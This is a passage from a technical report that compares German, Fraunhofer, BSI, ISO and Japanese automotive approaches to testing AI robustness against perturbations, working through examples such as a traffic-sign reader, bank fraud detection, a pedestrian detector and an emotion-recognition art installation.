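| Likelihood and impact analysis | About 5 pages | About 3 pages |
| Robustness evaluation | About 2 pages | About 2 pages |
| Mitigations | About 3 pages | About 2 pages |

Perturbation tests belong to the fourth step. DIN counts the threat model, the impact analysis and the evaluation together as risk assessment. A test result is therefore one part of the assessment that the provider uses to decide which risks to reduce. In the ISO/IEC procedure, by contrast, the verdict depends largely on how the result compares with the threshold.

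For corruption robustness, the traffic-sign company might start by describing where and when drivers will use the system and how much harm it will accept. It then lists threats, such as sensor noise, a wet lens, low sun and a camera that has slipped out of position. This makes the company think about causes before it opens a library of ready-made image filters. Third, it measures its cameras and finds noise levels of up to 25 on winter evenings. This gives it a reason to test beyond 25 and makes its failed test at level 30 relevant. The company can fit a better sensor, train the model on noisy photographs or restrict the system to daytime, and then test again.

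The company could still avoid testing with the strong noise by lowering its estimate of how often that noise occurs. This would be hard to defend if it had measurements on file, but if it had only asked its engineers for a rating such as "unlikely", the rating would be hard to disprove. Much of the method's value therefore depends on whether the likelihoods come from measurements or from engineers' judgment.

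Under corruption robustness, DIN also defines distributional shift and sample selection bias, which are not perturbations in the narrow sense. Distributional shift means that the data in use differ from the training data. Sample selection bias means that the developers' sample did not represent the real population from the start. If the company collected all its photographs in Bavaria, it needs photographs from Norway to discover that the model has trouble with Norwegian signs, because adding noise to the Bavarian ones will not reveal this. A threat analysis can identify the problem, but a tester who starts with a list of filters would probably miss it.

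For adversarial robustness, the company has to consider who might attack the system. A prankster might put a printed sticker on a sign, while a competitor might buy the car and extract the network from its computer. These attackers differ in their access to the network, which affects the choice of attack. Only an attacker with access can directly calculate the gradient for the Fast Gradient Sign Method. The company should include such attacks even if it assumes its network will stay secret, because attackers can compute a perturbation on a similar network of their own, and it often works on the target too. An optimistic threat model makes the test easy, as a low noise level does, but is harder to spot because it looks like expert analysis.

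DIN SPEC 92001-2 calls for the steps to take place in digital, simulated or physical environments, depending on where developers build the system and where customers use it. The company can change the pixels of a stored photograph, place a sticker on a sign in a simulated street, or print the sticker and drive past it. A pattern that fools the model as an image file may stop working when a camera photographs it at an angle in the rain. A model may also withstand tiny changes to every pixel but fail when one large, visible sticker is added. A digital attack with a small limit *ε* on every pixel therefore doesn't test the system against a threat model based on stickers.

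The two evaluation clauses cover each kind of robustness in two pages, which is short for what a provider has to decide at this point. DIN aims the series at companies in all sectors, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and that length leaves little room for perturbation sizes or pass marks that would suit a bank, a hospital and a car maker alike. The company's own analysis of likelihood and impact will be more helpful for deciding how strong the noise should be.

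### Fifty-three requirements and two risk classes

DIN SPEC 92001-2 contains 53 technical requirements, which DIN sorts into priority categories. How strictly the requirements apply depends on the risk of the AI module, DIN's term for the AI part of a larger system. Under Part 1 of the series, which describes the overall quality model, a module is high-risk if it matters for safety, security, privacy or ethics, and low-risk otherwise.

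DIN's *KI-Qualität sichern*, a German leaflet on Part 1, states that for high-risk modules, deviations from the defined quality requirements are either forbidden or need a justification. The English version, *Ensuring AI quality*, says they are "either permitted or require appropriate justification", which must be a translation error, as it would make the rule almost pointless. The recommendations for low-risk modules are less strict.

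Matching effort to risk is sensible in principle, since an app that sorts holiday photographs does not need the same work as a car's brakes. But it can be hard to decide which risk class a system belongs to. DIN gives the automatic classification of texts and images as an example of harmless AI, yet a traffic-sign reader also classifies images, and its risk depends on how the car uses its output. A company that describes the reader as a speed-limit reminder for drivers may arrive at the lower class, but the higher class is hard to avoid if the car brakes on the reader's output. A supplier that sells the same reader to several car makers may not know which description is correct.

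DIN suggests in Part 2 that developers and operators assign their modules to risk categories themselves. The provider therefore makes an important decision before the threat analysis begins, and an assessor who looks only at the test results will not notice it. The assessor can address this by first asking for the classification and for the uses the provider intended and ruled out.

The main advantage of a risk-based method is that it gives the provider reasons to spend little on disturbances that are conceivable but rare or harmless. DIN's leaflet on Part 2 therefore overstates what the method can do when it quotes Stephan Hinze, managing director of neurocat, as saying that companies can use it to make their software more resistant to "all conceivable disruptive processes". The leaflet is also promotional, and in it DIN recommends the DIN SPEC format to companies as an effective marketing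 instrument.

DIN has since published *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical specification on identifying and analysing risks over the whole life cycle of an AI system. It has also published *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), which covers losses of performance that no attacker has caused. Monitoring fills a gap in the method, because the traffic-sign company has to estimate *p* before it sells any systems. Records from cars on the road can later show that fog or noise is more common than the company thought.

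### AIC4: a risk analysis divided between two companies

BSI wrote AIC4, its catalogue for AI cloud services, for a situation in which no single company has all the information needed to estimate the risk. A customer who rents an image recognition service knows its intended use and can estimate how often bad images occur and how serious an error would be. The cloud provider knows the model and how it fails. With the same model and failure rate, a wrong label is a nuisance in a holiday album but may be a disaster in a hospital. The Fraunhofer catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues can call for each disturbance to be judged in view of the application because each assessment covers one application, whereas a cloud provider may have thousands of customers and not know how most of them use the service.

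BSI responds by making the provider disclose enough for the customer to finish the risk analysis. AIC4 extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for secure cloud computing, and relies on it for the basics. The C5 criterion OIS-06 requires systematic risk management. Criterion SR-02, from AIC4's Security and Robustness area, adds that the provider must consider AI-specific attacks in that process, including attacks that extract data from a model. An ordinary perturbation test would not find extraction attacks, because it checks for wrong answers and a model can leak its training data while answering correctly.

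The criteria for Security and Robustness and for Performance and Functionality also require the provider to systematically analyse the consequences of a lack of robustness and to put safeguards in place to improve robustness. As in DIN's method, the provider should choose tests based on a risk analysis. That analysis is harder here, though, because most of the harm would occur in companies the provider has never visited.

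BSI expects the auditor to cover all relevant processes and control measures and to document the results in detail, which is different from testing a model. For SR-02, an auditor could check whether the provider's list of risks includes adversarial attacks, who assessed them and when, and which safeguards followed. A provider that underestimated a simple attack could do well on all these checks even if that attack defeats its model. The auditor would need technical knowledge, and probably some tests, to notice.

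How much an auditor can find out also depends on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal values, which the auditor needs for attacks that use gradients. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, data, documentation and the provider's internal test results. Process audits rely mostly on outside-the-box access, and an auditor with only that access can check whether a test took place but cannot repeat it.

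### What the customer can do with the report

According to BSI, the audit report must give customers transparent information about the form of robustness the service has, the extent to which the provider ensures it, and any limitations. This information is more useful when the provider is precise. For example, "The service is robust to image noise" states the form of robustness but is almost useless to a customer. A customer can compare its own cameras against a more specific statement, such as "On 10,000 street photographs, accuracy falls from 95% to 88% at noise level 15; we have not tested higher levels."

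Owotogbe and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call a robustness claim. It must identify the system or component, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions, and the acceptance criterion the result must meet. Their example is a classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy under noise of a stated severity. BSI's three points cover the conditions and the result fairly well but omit an acceptance criterion. The omission makes some sense, because a figure that is good enough for one customer may be far too low for another. However, a customer who expects the report to contain a verdict on robustness will be disappointed.

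The customer therefore has to set its own threshold, and it can often run its own tests too. If its cameras produce noisier images than those in the provider's tests, it can add noise to 1,000 of its own photographs, send them to the service and count the errors. Black-box access is enough for this test but not for calculating the gradients for a strong attack, so the customer depends much more on the provider and the auditor for adversarial robustness.

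A report can also become outdated. BSI recommends that customers ask for reports at the start and then regularly, for example every year, but it developed AIC4 for services that keep improving by learning from new training data. A provider may replace the model several times between reports, and a new version that is more accurate on clean photographs may be less robust to noise. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in the data, the model and the conditions of use among the reasons evidence of robustness goes out of date. A careful customer would keep its own noisy photographs and retest the service with them after every update.

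### Can an auditor judge robustness at all?

Two of BSI's statements about AIC4 seem to conflict. On the catalogue's web page, BSI describes a baseline level of security that independent auditors can reliably assess. But it also considers it an open question whether robustness can be audited, because researchers have yet to clarify many fundamental issues, especially for neural networks.

An auditor can reliably establish that a provider analysed certain attacks, took certain measures and described the limits of its service. It is much harder to establish whether the model will withstand the disturbances a customer encounters, and BSI does not promise that an audit will establish this. BSI warns that having a report does not imply that robustness is appropriate for the application at hand.

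KPMG, an audit firm, tells cloud providers that they can use AIC4 to demonstrate the robustness of their machine learning services in line with the EU AI Act. KPMG has a commercial interest in audits, and BSI's more cautious account is the better guide to what its own catalogue can support. A customer who reads only KPMG's account might take an AIC4 report as proof and not compare it with their own application. BSI does not review the reports, so nobody else would necessarily make that comparison.

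BSI's treatment of explainability, another area of AIC4, helps to explain its caution. Providers decide how much explanation their service needs and which measures follow, so their decisions largely shape the content of the criteria. BSI therefore demands special openness about procedure and wants the report to cover the need for explanation, the measures and their limits. It calls the auditability of explainability an open question, in almost the same words it uses for robustness. BSI seems to reason the same way about perturbation tests, wanting providers to show what they did where it cannot say which test is right.

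This position is defensible as long as the customer is competent. A large insurer may have staff who can read a robustness report critically, but a small firm that rents a language service to sort its emails probably does not, and it still bears the remaining risk.

BSI has decided to leave AIC4 unchanged while international work continues, but it has replaced the 2020 version of C5 with C5:2026, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. An auditor who combines AIC4 with the new C5 will have to check that the basic criteria AIC4 relies on still fit. C5 is a legal precondition for many service providers, according to heise online, whereas AIC4 has remained voluntary.

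### The finance catalogue: methods for each criterion

According to BSI, an auditor would need suitable and reliable test criteria, methods and tools to issue security certificates for AI. BSI presents AIC4 as an initial result of its work towards these. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* goes further on methods and tools.

The catalogue contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas, one of which is security and robustness. For each one, BSI provides the requirements to evaluate, suitable test methods, guidance, possible tools, and references to existing rules and standards. An accompanying study describes how the project team developed the criteria from real uses in finance and shows how to apply them from development through to live operation. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, a summary by the security firm usd, stresses the link between procedural questions and technical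 tests, which is a clear advance on AIC4.

BSI only suggests these methods, so a bank may use others, but an assessor can ask why it chose a weaker method than the one suggested. A bank that adopts a named method, such as Projected Gradient Descent, still has to choose the perturbation size and the number of steps, and decide how many failures it will tolerate.

A loan model shows why a perturbation test has to tolerate some changed decisions. Suppose a tester raises or lowers each applicant's income by 1% and checks whether the decision changes. Any model that approves or rejects applicants based on income must have a dividing line, and decisions will change for applicants close to it. A failure rate of zero is therefore impossible for any useful model of this kind. The bank has to decide how many changed decisions are too many, and the number depends on how many applicants are near the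 line as well as on the quality of the model.

Finance suits the risk-based approach in one respect, which is that much of the harm comes in euros. Take a bank that receives 2,000 fraudulent payments a month, worth €400 each on average. Its model catches 90% of them, so the bank loses

200 × €400 = €80,000 a month

Now the tester perturbs the fraudulent payments as a criminal might, by splitting each one into smaller amounts, and the model catches only 70%. If every fraudster did this, the bank would lose €240,000, which is €160,000 more than before. If only one in ten did, the extra loss would be €16,000. The bank can justify its threshold by comparing these sums with the cost of a better model. A car maker will find it harder to justify a threshold because it has to weigh injuries. But a threshold based on one in ten would soon be too lenient because fraudsters copy what works, which is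 also why the company could not rely on crafted stickers being rare.

The catalogue also gives the bank some control over which tests apply. According to a summary by the consulting firm iason, an assessment begins with a questionnaire about the system's characteristics and risk profile, which is used to tailor the evaluation. The bank may carry out the assessment itself or hire an external auditor. If the bank answers that outsiders cannot influence the model's inputs, the assessment may leave out the tests against fraudsters.

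## Start from the application: the Fraunhofer assessment catalogue

BSI wrote its finance catalogue for a single industry, while Poretschkin and colleagues at Fraunhofer treat each application separately. Their catalogue has about 160 pages of risks, questions, metrics and safeguards, but no general pass mark for robustness. The provider determines what its application has to withstand, and the assessor checks whether the provider's reasoning and test results are sound.

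### Why the catalogue has no general pass marks

The main argument is that a score good enough for one use can be too low for another. BLEU, for example, rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a human one. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A general threshold of 35 would accept tools that translate medical letters too poorly, a threshold of 45 would reject tools that are good enough for social media, and a threshold of 40 would do both.

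A perturbation test needs both a severity and a threshold, and a general rule can set either one wrongly. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024) compares two systems that recognise people in camera images. One switches on the light at a front door, and the other helps to run a regional train without a driver. Missing someone in heavy rain would leave a visitor in the dark in the first case but may kill someone in the second, so the two systems need different thresholds. The right severity also differs between uses, as it does for atmospheric turbulence.

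Leaving out the numbers also makes it easier for a provider to choose convenient ones. Poretschkin and colleagues try to prevent this by asking for a reason at each step between the application and the test. They think BSI's AIC4 falls short here because it neither spells out the requirements nor explains how to assess whether a particular system meets them.

### From protection needs to an overall argument

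An assessment covers up to six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It first works down from the application to the criteria:

1. Protection needs. The provider rates the damage that a failure could do in each dimension as low, medium or high, and can skip the dimensions with a low rating.
2. Risk analysis. Each remaining dimension has several risk areas. For each area, the provider identifies the risks that matter in this application and states how much risk may remain.
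3. Criteria. The provider chooses metrics and a target interval for each, meaning the range in which the result has to fall. This is the catalogue's version of a threshold.

The assessment then works back up from the evidence to a verdict:

4. Measures. The provider documents what it has done to the data, to the AI component and to the hardware and software around it, and what it will do during operation. The evidence can be a written explanation, a test report or a description of a process.
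5. Overall argument. The provider argues that the measures meet the criteria, first for each risk area, then for each dimension and finally for the whole application, where conflicts between dimensions also count.

This structure lets an assessor trace a test back to its criterion, then to the risk analysis, and then to what the provider wrote about the application. An assessor can spot a gap in this reasoning without having an opinion on the right severity. But if the risk analysis underestimates a perturbation, the criteria and tests will too, and the reasoning will be consistent but wrong. An assessor can discover this by running independent tests. Poretschkin and colleagues note that such tests give an assessment more weight, but they leave them optional.

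A system can miss a target and still pass. The provider records the deviation and rates the dimension's remaining risks as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. In the final step, the assessor may accept gaps that are within reasonable limits and plausibly unavoidable because of trade-offs, for example between accuracy and fairness. This is more lenient than ISO/IEC's draft, where the result depends largely on whether the system meets the threshold.

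### What the provider must document about perturbed inputs

Reliability is the only dimension that cannot have low protection needs. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if wrong outputs did almost no damage, the provider could replace the system with a random generator, and assessing it would be pointless. The rating is high if an error can injure people or cause major financial damage, and medium if the worst outcome is moderate financial damage, as with a poor route planner.

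The dimension has five risk areas: performance on ordinary inputs, robustness, inputs the system is not meant to process, the system's estimates of its own uncertainty, and changes during operation. Robustness covers perturbed inputs that the system should still handle correctly, up to the highest level of perturbation at which the AI component has to work. The catalogue calls this limit the application boundary.

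The table lists the entries that concern perturbed inputs. In the identifiers, RO stands for robustness and IM for "intercepting errors at model level", which covers inputs beyond the boundary.

| Identifier | What the provider documents | Examples in the catalogue | Severities, numbers and who sets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-R-RO-RI-01 | Expected perturbations, possible damage, the boundary and the objectives | Sensor noise, late or poor data, distortion, displaced objects, weather, adversarial examples | Provider estimates frequency and intensity for each |
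| RE-R-RO-CR-01 | The boundary in measurable terms, as far as possible | Occlusion of pedestrians, signal-to-noise ratio in speech | Provider sets the limit and any graded levels |
| RE-R-RO-CR-02 | Robustness metrics, with reasons | None | Provider sets and justifies a target for each type of perturbation |
| RE-R-RO-CR-03 | How well the data cover the boundary | None | Provider sets a coverage target |
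| RE-R-RO-ME-01 | Choice of test data and how they differ from the training data | Image rotation, adversarial attacks | No figure; provider justifies the choice |
| RE-R-RO-ME-02 | Any special training data for robustness | Extra examples of near-collisions | No figure |
| RE-R-RO-ME-03 | The search for rare and difficult inputs | A ball rolling out from behind a parked vehicle | No figure |
| RE-R-RO-ME-04 | How training makes the model more robust | Training on altered or adversarial inputs | Refers to the provider's desired level |
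| RE-R-RO-ME-05 | Tests of the AI component and their results | The perturbations from RI-01 | Results, for comparison with the provider's targets |
| RE-R-RO-ME-06 | Tests of the complete application in real conditions | Changed input distributions | Provider chooses which of its targets apply |
| RE-R-RO-ME-07 | Checks on inputs during operation | Wrong format, outliers | Provider sets minimum requirements |
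| RE-R-RO-ME-08 | Checks on outputs during operation | A pedestrian apparently moving at 35 km/h | No figure |
| RE-R-RO-OA | The argument that the results meet the criteria, and any deviations | None | Uses the provider's targets; assessor judges the argument |
| RE-R-IM-RI-01 and CR-01 to CR-03 | Which inputs beyond the boundary the system must detect, and how it then responds | Excessive noise, a foreign language, a drone in a street canyon | Provider sets coverage, the tolerable rate of failed detections and the response time |
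| RE-R-IM-ME-01, ME-04 and ME-07 | Data and tests for this detection | Data from a related task | Results, for comparison with the provider's requirements |

These entries prescribe no severity or threshold. Their main strength is that they require the provider to set a target for each type of perturbation within the boundary. The provider must also estimate how often and how strongly each perturbation occurs, whereas ISO/IEC's draft only recommends justifying the intensity.

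Under ME-01, the entry on test data, the company has to discuss whether the test perturbations vary enough to reveal a model that has only learned the perturbations used in training. For example, an image model trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may pass a test with the same rotation and still fail at 45 degrees.

### A pedestrian detector, value by value

Suppose a company wants an assessment of a pedestrian detector for driverless cars. The protection needs are high, and this is in fact one of the catalogue's own examples. The robustness questions then require at least nine decisions (all the figures are invented):

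1. Whom the detector must find. Mock and colleagues raise the cases of a person with only one hand in the picture and a person more than 100 metres away. The company chooses everyone within 80 metres.
2. Which perturbations to consider. The company lists sensor noise, rain, dirt on the lens and occlusion by parked cars. The remaining steps follow occlusion.
3. How often and how strongly it occurs. In the company's recordings, one pedestrian in five is partly hidden, and some are 90% hidden.
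4. Where the boundary lies. The detector must cope with pedestrians who are up to 60% hidden.
5. Which levels to test. The company uses three bands: up to 20%, 20 to 40% and 40 to 60% hidden.
6. Which metric to use. The company chooses the miss rate, which is the number of missed pedestrians divided by the number of all pedestrians. This ignores false alarms, so it needs another metric for those.
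7. Which targets to set. The miss rate may be at most 1%, 2% and 5% in the three bands.
8. How much data to collect. Three bands, four distances and three kinds of light make 36 cells, and the company has to decide how many pedestrians each cell needs.
9. Whether a missed target matters. The measured miss rates are 0.8%, 1.7% and 6%, so the detector misses the last target. The company records this, and the assessor decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

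The eighth decision shows how far apart a formally complete test and a convincing one can be. The simplest coverage check in the catalogue is whether every cell contains data, so 36 pedestrians would be enough. To be 95% confident that the miss rate in a cell is below a target *m*, the company needs *n* independent pedestrians without a single miss, where

(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For targets of 1%, 2% and 5%, *n* is 299, 149 and 59. With 12 cells in each band, that makes

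12 × (299 + 149 + 59) = 6,084 pedestrians

and more if the detector misses any of them. An assessor can do this calculation in a few minutes, and should, because the catalogue's robustness entries contain no minimum sample size.

The fourth decision is the most tempting to revise, because the detector meets every remaining target if the company moves the boundary from 60% to 40% after seeing the results. But in the catalogue, pedestrians who are 40 to 60% hidden then move to the area for intercepting errors, where the company has to plan a detection method and a response, or justify having none. Detection is difficult here because a picture of a parked car with a leg behind it looks quite normal. The company might have to add another sensor or make the car slow down beside parked vehicles. Under ISO/IEC's draft, by contrast, a provider can avoid testing a difficult condition by declaring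 it outside the domain.

The assessor still has to notice that the boundary has moved. For tests of the detection method, the provider must document any changes to the test data after poor results. The corresponding entry for robustness tests requires only the results and the lessons learned. An assessor would therefore be wise to ask for a version of the boundary dated before the first test.

### Where adversarial attacks belong

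Poretschkin and colleagues place adversarial examples in the robustness area, next to sensor noise and bad weather. They regard such examples mainly as signs of a weakness that matters even if nobody attacks the model. DIN SPEC 92001-2, by contrast, treats attacks separately and starts with a threat model.

The safety and security dimension covers defences around the model. For example, the provider has to describe how it keeps the model's weights confidential and how it protects the system against software that carries out adversarial attacks. The catalogue illustrates the difference between this dimension and robustness with a face recognition system that can be fooled by a photograph. Having the AI application check whether the face blinks counts as robustness, while adding an infrared camera counts as safety and security.

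This arrangement prevents a provider from dismissing adversarial examples on the grounds that nobody would attack it, but it also separates the analysis of attackers from the robustness test. A provider's security analysis might cover attackers who have the network's weights, while its robustness test uses only an attack that works without them. Each part could look complete on its own. The robustness objectives should match the security measures, so an assessor has grounds to object, but has to read the two parts together to see the mismatch. The robustness entries do not specify an attack, a maximum perturbation size or a number of attempts.

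### Foundation models: test the application instead

The catalogue relies on a description of the inputs that a system should process. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to describe the possible inputs systematically for foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Without such a description, testers have no boundary to test up to. They also can't estimate the damage unless they know the particular use.

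The Fraunhofer catalogue is used to assess the finished application. Published benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but a model that summarises general texts well may do badly on legal documents or calls for tenders. For specialised tasks, developers and auditors need to write their own test cases with data from the application.

This changes the robustness tests in several ways, including the choice of perturbations. Mock and colleagues point out that a foundation model's answer can vary with the word order of the input, so rewording is as natural a test for text as noise is for photographs. For software that searches job applications for certificates, a tester could reorder the sentences in 200 applications and count how often the software finds different certificates. The provider would have to decide how many versions of each application to try and how many changed answers to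 tolerate. This test would not reveal a certificate that the model invents every time, so the tester also needs applications with known correct answers.

The boundary can also be a count. In one example, a language model reads a text about somebody flipping a coin and has to work out which side ends up on top. The domain includes texts with up to two flips, so a text with three is outside it. This boundary is as precise as a degree of occlusion. It is much harder to find something to count for a program that summarises contracts. Length is one candidate, but a short contract can be more difficult than a long one. It can also be unclear which summaries are correct, and then a drop in performance means little.

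Many applications fetch information from search engines or databases while they run and add it to the model's input. Perturbing only the user's question would miss errors in this information. Because the external systems and the foundation model can change after the assessment, Mock and colleagues want tests to continue during operation.

Foundation models can also help with testing, for example by generating pictures of critical traffic situations that would be dangerous to stage. Such pictures make it easier to fill the 36 cells of the pedestrian example, but the company would still have to show under ME-01 that they resemble the real perturbation closely enough.

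The 2024 paper lists manipulative inputs under safety and security. These include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides or inserts instructions in the text a model reads. An assessor using both Fraunhofer documents therefore has to look for attacks under two dimensions.

### Two assessments of an art installation

According to the catalogue's foreword, Fraunhofer has tried it in pilot assessments with companies. A group in Graz has published more detailed accounts. One of them, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025), assesses part of RIOT, an art installation that shows a film while a webcam records the viewer's face. Software classifies the viewer's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

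They rated the protection needs for reliability as medium, since an error would spoil the experience without doing major harm. The original developers had moved on, so the group had to judge the system from existing documents. It found that robustness tests were missing and the documentation was incomplete, and concluded that the system could be certified for reliability only after improvements in both. The catalogue helped reveal that tests were missing but was less helpful for designing them, because it contains little guidance on how to answer its questions. Autischer and colleagues suggest that the more technical audit catalogue of TÜV Austria, the subject of *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), could provide this guidance.

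In the follow-up, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software so that they could test and improve it. The rebuilt original was right about 54% of the time, but its confidence was only about 27%, close to the 25% that an even split between four emotions would give. The entropy of its answers was 1.38, just below the maximum for four options, ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The accuracy figures in the documentation had not revealed this low confidence.

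The group then trained a larger network on 23,630 images and altered copies of them, 259,930 images in all. The alterations included rotation, darkness, high contrast, light noise, blur, and shapes that imitate head coverings and strands of hair. The robustness tests used the same kinds of alteration. Accuracy on the test data was 68.19% overall, 54.89% on blurred images, and above 66% with every other alteration.

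Autischer and colleagues had set a minimum accuracy of 60%, which the system met overall but not under blur. They accepted the blur result because the operators can control blur at the installation site, and concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability. They also accepted an accuracy of only 45.61% for viewers over 70, because older people were not the main audience and they could not find more training data.

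The decision on blur is defensible for an art installation with a fixed webcam, but the argument for it has gaps. The paper gives no separate target for blur and no figure for its strength. If blurred images are within the application boundary, criterion CR-02 requires a target for them, and if that target were 60%, the company or artist would have to record a deviation of about 5 points. If blurred images are outside the boundary, the system should detect them or the provider should explain why the system need not. A fixed camera does not rule out blur, because viewers move, especially when a film is meant to frighten them. A few hundred frames from the installation would show how blurred the faces are.

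The good results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the model was trained on the same kinds of alteration. ME-01 would require the group to discuss whether the test versions differed enough from the training versions. A test with a perturbation not used in training, such as compression artefacts from a cheap webcam, would have been more informative.

The people who judged the blur result had also built the model. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that an independent assessment would provide additional validation. An outside assessor with the same catalogue and figures could have applied the 60% minimum to blur and withheld approval until someone measured the webcam's images.

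## Start from road conditions and their physical causes: automotive guidance

Carmakers have an advantage over the group that assessed the art installation, because much of what disturbs a car's sensors is weather and light, which other people already measure. Meteorologists record how thick the fog gets on a given stretch of road, and optics explains how fog affects an image. Automotive engineers can therefore try to derive their perturbations from the car's sensors and its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in), both of which the manufacturer has to specify anyway.

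The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) develops this idea in detail in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026). JAMA concedes that nobody can list every situation, because natural phenomena and traffic combine in practically infinite ways. But a sensor can go wrong in far fewer ways. Cameras depend on visible light, radar on radio waves, and lidar, which measures distances with a laser, on infrared light. A disturbance has to weaken, block, bend or drown out one of these signals, or disrupt the processing behind it. A list of such mechanisms can therefore cover weather that nobody thought of, as long as that weather acts through one of them.

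If this is right, two companies that use the same sensors on the same roads should choose similar perturbation families. Severity would be measured in physical units, such as metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour, which an assessor could compare with weather records. Under ISO/IEC's procedure, an assessor can make that comparison only if the provider has chosen to justify its tests with measurements.

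JAMA also argues against driving until something goes wrong. It cites an estimate that demonstrating safety at 95% confidence takes about 11 billion miles, and the company would have to start again after changing the system. Even after that much driving, the cars may never have encountered a critical condition. Databases of recorded traffic are cheaper, but they often lack information on why a sensor made a mistake.

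### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

The older safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. But a camera that is working properly can still miss a pedestrian because the sun is low behind her. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards.

Its central concept is the triggering condition. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that this is a condition under which a system's performance limitation, such as a weak sensor, or a gap in its specification becomes dangerous. In the example, the limitation is that the camera cannot record very bright and very dark areas in one picture, the triggering condition is low sun ahead, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car does not brake. If the car also has a radar that reliably detects pedestrians, low sun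 may not be a triggering condition. Engineers therefore have to derive the list of triggering conditions from each design and can't copy it from another car.

Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Known hazardous scenarios lead to perturbation tests. For low sun, developers could test the car with the sun at 5, 10 and 15 degrees above the horizon, change the design if the car fails, and test again. Unknown hazardous scenarios require a search, for example with random combinations of conditions or long drives on public roads. If the search finds that low sun reflected in a wet road is hazardous, that scenario becomes known and joins the planned tests. Developers aim to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

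Acceptable risk is defined for the whole vehicle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company starts from a general principle, such as a risk no greater than that of a competent human driver, and breaks it down into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

Their example is a car that allows hands-free driving only on motorways. On an ordinary road beside a motorway, the system wrongly places the car on the motorway and makes hands-free driving available. The driver turns it on, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, this hazard gets the lowest rating, which brings no special safety requirements, partly because the situation is rare and the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the company still has to assess the remaining risk, because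 the error could injure people and the driver may not manage to correct it. The ISO 21448 analysis leads to a perturbation test with errors in the satellite positioning data, which a test plan based on ISO 26262 could easily omit.

### From a cause to a range of values

A company can learn from a hazard analysis that it should test in fog, but not how thick the fog should be. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), helps companies decide this for automated driving on motorways. Like JAMA, ISO divides critical scenarios into perception, traffic and vehicle control scenarios. However, the standard explains the physical principles and describes the perception scenarios only in informative annexes.

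JAMA first sorts causes according to whether they lie in the car and its sensors, in the surroundings, or in the object that the sensors should recognise, then subdivides them down to properties such as colour and material. Next, it lists the mechanisms by which each type of sensor can fail and combines the two lists in a matrix for each type. The radar matrix has more than a hundred rows of causes. Symbols in the cells mark each effect as small, medium or great. Dense fog has a small effect on a radar signal and a great effect on a lidar signal, while heavy rain has a medium effect on radar. A company that tests only its camera in fog would learn little about how the whole car performs.

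The matrix also reduces the number of tests, because JAMA treats causes that act through the same mechanism as interchangeable. For example, an even film of water and an even coat of snow on a radar's cover both weaken its signal, so a tester can choose either one. The chosen cause must produce conditions at least as severe as any in the operating domain. This severity rule is stricter than any in the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

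It is less clear that an AI model treats such causes as interchangeable. In the 2019 experiment with noise and blur, training on one kind of blur also helped against other kinds, which is some evidence that it does. But fog and a dirty windscreen reduce contrast in different ways. Fog hides distant cars more than near ones, while dirt hides whatever is behind it, so a model may have learned to cope with one and not the other. JAMA also lets testers consider how well they can reproduce a cause, which is practical but favours disturbances that are easy to reproduce.

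JAMA bases the range of each disturbance on two kinds of evidence. The first is the law. If the authorities close a road when visibility falls below 50 metres, the car need not drive there in thicker fog. The second is statistics on rainfall, brightness and the height of the sun. Both are better than a developer's guess, but both still involve judgement. If a company leaves out rain above a certain intensity because it falls during only 0.1% of driving hours, 100,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year will still spend a total of 30,000 hours a year in such rain. The legal limits also need checking. JAMA gives 15 centimetres in one place as the height of a step in the road that requires repair, and 3 centimetres in another as the maintenance limit on motorways.

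JAMA bases its pass criterion on a principle that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations set out in 2019, that automated vehicles must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents resulting in injury or death. To pass, the car must avoid a collision wherever a competent and careful human driver could, even with the perception disturbance added. The criterion applies to the whole system, so a camera may fail in fog if the radar compensates. Version 4 (March 2026) added pedestrians and cyclists and extended the blocked-view scenarios to ordinary roads.

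The scheme is much less useful against attackers. A sticker that fools a sign reader reaches the camera as ordinary light, so an analysis of fog, glare and dirt gives no reason to test for it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, does explicitly cover the vulnerability of neural networks to attacks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). A company must therefore address such stickers in its safety argument, but it still has to choose which ones to test.

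### Fog, measured as visibility

In fog, water droplets scatter light, so less light from an object reaches an automated car's camera and more stray light does. The image loses contrast, and the loss increases with distance. The camera disturbances that JAMA models in detail include loss of contrast from obstacles in the air.

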